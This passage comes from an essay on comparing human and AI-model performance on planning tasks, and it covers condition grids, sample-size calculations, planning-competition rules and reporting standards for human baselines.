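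Human curves are harder to extend than model curves. People get tired, and a 40-hour task takes a person about a week of working days, with nights to rest and perhaps think about the problem. A model can work through the night. Giving both 40 hours of work would therefore give the person far more calendar time, while giving both the same calendar time would let the model work more hours. Extra time may also do little for people on some tasks. The four-in-a-row players, for example, did not play better with more seconds per move.

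People also leave, and those who stay may be unusual. Suppose that two hours into a test, five people have a score of 20 and five have a score of 60, for an average of 40. If the five low scorers leave, the average of those remaining rises to 60, although nobody has improved. Testers can avoid this by continuing to count the last score of each person who leaves. This is a fair measure of what people achieved, but it may understate what they could have achieved had they stayed. The choice can matter, because about a quarter of the people who started the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles in the study by LeGris and colleagues left early.

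Expense is probably the hardest limit. The original METR study used 2,529 hours of human work. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, and half of all attempts failed. It would need 180 attempts and 7,200 hours, nearly three times as many as the original study. In January 2026, METR's test included 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

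Cotra describes a further problem with very long tasks. One person has to debug a program more or less alone, because each step depends on the last. But a team would usually divide up a project that would take one person several months, and might finish it much sooner. One person's working time may then be a poor measure of how hard the project is. Cotra discusses a colleague's proposal to use the calendar time that a large team would need instead. That would be a fairer match for a model that can run many copies of itself at once, but it would make human baselines even more expensive to collect.

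## Designing a fair comparison

Human baselines are expensive, so testers should decide what they want to claim before they recruit anyone. "The model plans better than people" is too vague to test. A testable version is "On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the model submits a valid plan more often than adults on Prolific who have pen and paper." Another tester could work out from that sentence whom to recruit, what to give them and how to score the results.

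### A grid of conditions

Most planning comparisons can be described by who plans, what aids the planner has, and whether the planner can revise a plan after feedback. With two options for each, there are eight conditions. The scores below are invented.

| Planner | One submission | Up to three submissions, with the first error named |
|---|---|---|
| Person, unaided | 60% | 72% |
| Model, unaided | 50% | 70% |
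| Person, aided | 75% | 88% |
| Model, aided | 85% | 93% |

In this example, the aided people and the aided model use the same program, which shows where the blocks would be after any sequence of moves. Unaided people have nothing to write on, and the unaided model has no tools or saved notes. A real study would also have to state how many reasoning tokens the model could use.

For a claim about unaided ability, the relevant scores are the unaided ones with a single submission, where people lead by 10 points. For a claim about doing a job with normal aids, the relevant scores are the aided ones in the column that matches the job. If planners in that job usually hear about a mistake and can fix it, those scores are 93% for the model and 88% for people.

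Results from a single test condition can't establish a claim about learning. Testers would have to give people and the model a series of new problems, with the same feedback after each problem, and count how many problems people and the model each needed to reach a set score. A final test without feedback would show whether they had learned something general or had only repaired individual plans.

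Now suppose a tester has only two scores, from people with the program and the model without it. People lead by 75% to 50%. Some of that gap comes from the planners and some from the program, and there are two ways to divide it:

75 − 50 = (60 − 50) + (75 − 60) = 10 + 15

75 − 50 = (75 − 85) + (85 − 50) = −10 + 35

The first line compares the planners without the program, so people are 10 points better and the program adds 15 points to their score. The second compares them with the program, so people are 10 points worse and the program adds 35 points to the model's score. Both breakdowns are correct, but the tester can't calculate either from the two scores. If the model had the program and people did not, the model would win by 85% to 60%, the same 25-point margin by which people win when only they have it.

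Setting GPT-4's score with VAL against the original Blocksworld baseline is a mismatch of this sort.

Few studies need all eight cells. Two are enough to compare planners under one set of conditions, but separating the planner's effect from that of the aids takes all four cells in a column. Testers should assign people to conditions at random. Otherwise, the people who get the program may already be better planners.

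Testing the same people in several conditions requires fewer participants. *HumanVQA* did this with four ways of viewing an image, using 96 versions of the session so that every question appeared in every condition. In planning, however, habits can carry over from one condition to the next. The people who had to type long commands in O'Hara and Payne's eight-puzzle study still planned better after they switched to easy controls. When this might happen, it is safer to use a separate group for each condition.

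### What people and models should share

People and models should get the same task instances, because two random samples of problems can differ in difficulty. The presentation can differ as long as both versions contain the same facts. In a block-stacking task, for example, people might see a picture of the blocks while the model reads a description.

People and models should also be given the same answer format. When *HumanVQA* switched from two answer options per question to the original two to five, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and models' accuracy by 18 to 26.

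Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, suggest listing the demands a task places on people, such as memory or concentration, and the advantages people bring, such as experience of the world. They also recommend running a small pilot study to check that people understand the task, and giving each participant the problems in a random order. These steps catch mistakes that have nothing to do with planning, such as a confusing button.

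People and models should get equivalent instructions and practice. Van Duijn and colleagues note that attention checks can also make a comparison uneven. These checks remove careless participants, so if every run of the model counts, testers should report the human score with and without those participants.

Both sides also need the same validator and, if they can revise, the same messages from it. In *Position*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the validator separate from the system that produces the plan. They have seen task-specific checking code that could accept actions the rules don't allow. They also consider language models too unreliable to judge whether a plan is valid.

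Testers should set the same budget rule for people and models in advance, including when to stop a planner who is stuck. If they want to plot scores against time or cost, they should also save scores along the way. They should log every tool that people and models use. Logging has become more important for online studies because a participant can paste a problem into a chatbot, and without some check, the human baseline could partly measure a model's performance.

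The tasks should be new to everyone. Katz and colleagues point to free programs that generate random problems in more than 60 planning domains, but a newly generated problem may differ from an old one only in the names of its objects. A problem with many objects may also be easy. Moving a block in Blocksworld takes two steps, so a 20-block problem with a 10-step solution requires moving at most five blocks. Testers should therefore check the length and structure of the solutions as well as the number of objects.

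### How many people to test

Even a well-matched comparison can be inconclusive if the groups are small. Take the Blocksworld scores of 78% for people and about 88% for GPT-4 with VAL, and suppose a new study wants to detect a gap of that size. Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real. With the usual 5% significance level and one problem per participant, the number needed in each group is

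*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. For 78% and 88%, this gives 2.20 / 0.01, or about 220.

| Success rates to tell apart | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 78% and 98% | About 40 |
| 78% and 88% | About 220 |
| 50% and 60% | About 390 |
| 78% and 82% | About 1,570 |

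With 50 answers per group, the size of the original human study, the chance of detecting the 10-point gap would be only about one in four. The last row uses a four-point gap, the lead that Sel and colleagues reported over the human baseline.

Models are easier to test than people, so the two groups don't have to be the same size. If the model attempted 600 problems, about 155 people would be enough to detect the 10-point gap. Even with unlimited model answers, the study would still need about 135 people, because the human score would still be uncertain.

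For short tasks, these sample sizes are affordable. Paying 220 people at the original study's rates would cost roughly $1,100 per condition, before the recruitment site's fees.

Testers need more answers if each person solves several problems, because someone who solves one is more likely to solve the next. If each person solves *m* problems and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, testers need 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many answers as they would if the results were independent. Suppose 22 people solve 10 problems each, with a correlation of 0.3. Their 220 answers are equivalent to only 220 / 3.7, or about 59 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 220 independent answers, the tester would need 82 people. That is still far fewer than the 220 needed if each person solved one problem, but each has to work for much longer.

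The analysis should also allow for differences between tasks. A common method is to model the probability *p* that a particular person solves a particular task as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c* + *u* + *v*

Here *c* depends on the condition, *u* on how good the person is and *v* on how easy the task is. The result of interest is the difference in *c* between two conditions, and its uncertainty reflects both the people and the tasks that happened to be in the study. Running one model many times narrows the uncertainty about that model but gives no information about how other models would do.

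### Rules from planning competitions

Researchers who build conventional planning programs have compared them at the International Planning Competition since 1998. According to *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024), every planner in that year's main tracks had 8 GiB of memory. Planners had 30 minutes per task when the aim was a good or optimal plan, and five minutes when the aim was speed. The 30-minute limit also appears in the competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008.

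When any valid plan was accepted, the 2023 organizers scored each plan as *C*\*/*C*, the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the submitted one. If all steps have equal cost and the reference plan has four steps, a six-step plan scores 67%. The organizers tried to make the reference plan independent of the entrants, and in most cases they found an optimal one. ARC-AGI-3's efficiency standard, by contrast, depends on which people played each game.

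The International Planning Competition also has rules to stop entrants from tuning their programs to the test. In the 2026 numeric tracks, which involve quantities such as fuel, entrants submit their code before they know the tasks, and the organizers run it. Each team can enter at most two versions per track, and these must differ in more than minor settings. Teams may fix bugs afterward, but the organizers check that they have changed nothing else. Similar rules for harnesses would prevent developers from trying many versions on a benchmark and reporting only the best.

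Katz and colleagues want research on language models to adopt this rigor, including comparisons on the same hardware with the same time and memory limits. That standard is hard to apply literally. Corrêa and colleagues note that the model DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, so an 8 GiB limit would exclude it, and such a limit has no meaning for a person. Katz and colleagues also recommend reporting the full budget, including time, memory, model calls, retries and tools. This is easier to apply, and it lets readers judge whether a higher score justified the resources used.

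The argument about harnesses resembles one in planning competitions about portfolios, which combine several planners. In the 2023 classical tracks, teams described 25 of the 65 entries as portfolios. Critics object that a portfolio can get credit for work done mostly by one component. The organizers allowed portfolios anyway, partly because any definition would encourage people to design around it. Allowing them is reasonable when the aim is to rank complete systems, but a claim about what a model can do by itself requires a test without the other components.

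### What evaluators report about people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report basic facts about the participants, the time limits and the differences from the AI test. Developers should also summarize participants' scores and state what resources participants could use. For full credit, they should explain how they motivated participants, how long participants actually took and how uncertain the scores are. The standard also recommends calculating the sample size in advance.

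The standard gives a hypothetical example of how much effort a good baseline can take. In it, fifteen experts have eight hours, internet access without AI assistants, $200 an hour and a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. The standard warns that a badly run human test can make the experts look worse than they are, and so make a model seem more dangerous than it is. These requirements were written with chemistry and biology in mind, but they would suit planning tests almost unchanged.

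Actual reports often fall short. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

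Even in this comparison, the experts had to identify every correct answer on one virology test, while Gemini only had to pick one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version of that test and 44% on the harder one. The questions also differed slightly between versions, but the drop suggests that the format can matter as much as the choice of model.

Besides the missing time limits, the *HumanVQA* audit of benchmarks that combine images and text found similar gaps. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 28 did not give the number of participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. *HumanVQA* stresses that the original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot check.

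The V\* benchmark consists of questions about small details in large images and has a published human score of 98.95%. In *HumanVQA*, people scored at most 60.6% on a sample of V\* questions, even though they had only two answers to choose from. They saw the images at a fixed size, which may have made some details impossible to see. Zooming in is an external aid, and a baseline can be impossible to reproduce if the report doesn't say whether people could zoom.

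### Are people and models too different to match?

A critic could argue that a fair comparison is impossible. Unlike models, people get tired, and nobody has settled whether reasoning tokens are more like thought or notes. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that human abilities are so intertwined that researchers can't easily separate them, even in simple tasks.

Testers don't need to match the conditions for people and the model exactly if the result is the same under every reasonable match. They can test people with and without paper, and the model with small and large allowances of reasoning tokens. If the model beats people who have paper even when its allowance is small, the conclusion doesn't depend on what reasoning tokens correspond to in people. If the winner changes, testers should report that the result depends on the conditions.

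*HumanVQA* compared 20 models with people under four viewing conditions. Whether a model outscored people depended on the condition for only seven models. The other 13 scored either above people under all four conditions or below them under all four.

Some entrants in the 2023 planning competition could not handle certain features of the language that describes the tasks, so the organizers ran every planner on both the original version and a simplified one. They counted the better result in each domain. Testers could likewise offer people and models several formats and use the best for each, as long as the formats contain the same information and both sides get the same number of chances.

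This reply works less well for claims about unaided ability. People without paper and models without reasoning tokens may both be so far from their usual way of working that neither score means much. Testers may then have to settle for a narrower claim, such as one about how many blocks each can keep track of.

### Do only working conditions matter?

Another objection is that nobody schedules a fleet of trucks in their head, so unaided scores have little practical value. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) argue for realistic tests, though their concern is comparing AI systems, not human baselines. They suggest that AI often does worse at work than in the laboratory partly because the tests are unrealistic. They therefore collected examples of AI use from experts in financial services and developed them into 107 detailed test scenarios. They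 concede that true like-for-like comparisons may be "exceedingly difficult in the real world", because organizations tailor tests to their own needs.

The objection is right for claims about a job, and it even justifies some mismatched comparisons. Suppose a company's staff plan without software and score 60%, as in the invented grid, and a vendor offers a model with software that scores 85%. The company is choosing between those two options, so the gain is 25 points.

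But the company would make a better decision if it also knew that its staff would score 75% with the same software, which might cost much less than the model. It would also need that score before it could say the model was the better planner. Working conditions also change. When new software comes out, a company that has tested only complete packages has to start again, while one that has tested people and models with and without software at least knows how much each relied on it. And some claims, such as those about how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar task, are not about a job.

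### When to leave people out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts two main reasons for omitting a human baseline. The baseline would be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it would be uninformative, for example because the task is trivial for people or because weaker models already do far better than experts. The second reason would apply to a pen-and-paper baseline for Blocksworld with 477 blocks.

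A human baseline is also the wrong comparison when using a person is not an option. Someone choosing between a language model and a conventional planner should compare those two. Katz and colleagues add that the systems being compared should offer the same guarantees. A program that proves its plan is the shortest possible does much more work than a model that only has to find a valid plan, so their running times are not comparable.

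In other cases, the standard is absolute. A plan for a Mars lander has to keep the battery above its critical level, even if most people would fail to do this. Testers can measure how often the model's plans fail and compare that with the failure rate the mission can tolerate.

Where no such requirement exists, *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests asking a panel of experts to agree in advance on which scores would be concerning. Developers of weaker models can instead compare them with a leading model. The standard warns that this second method can hide a growing problem, because each new model may look unremarkable beside the last one even as capabilities grow.
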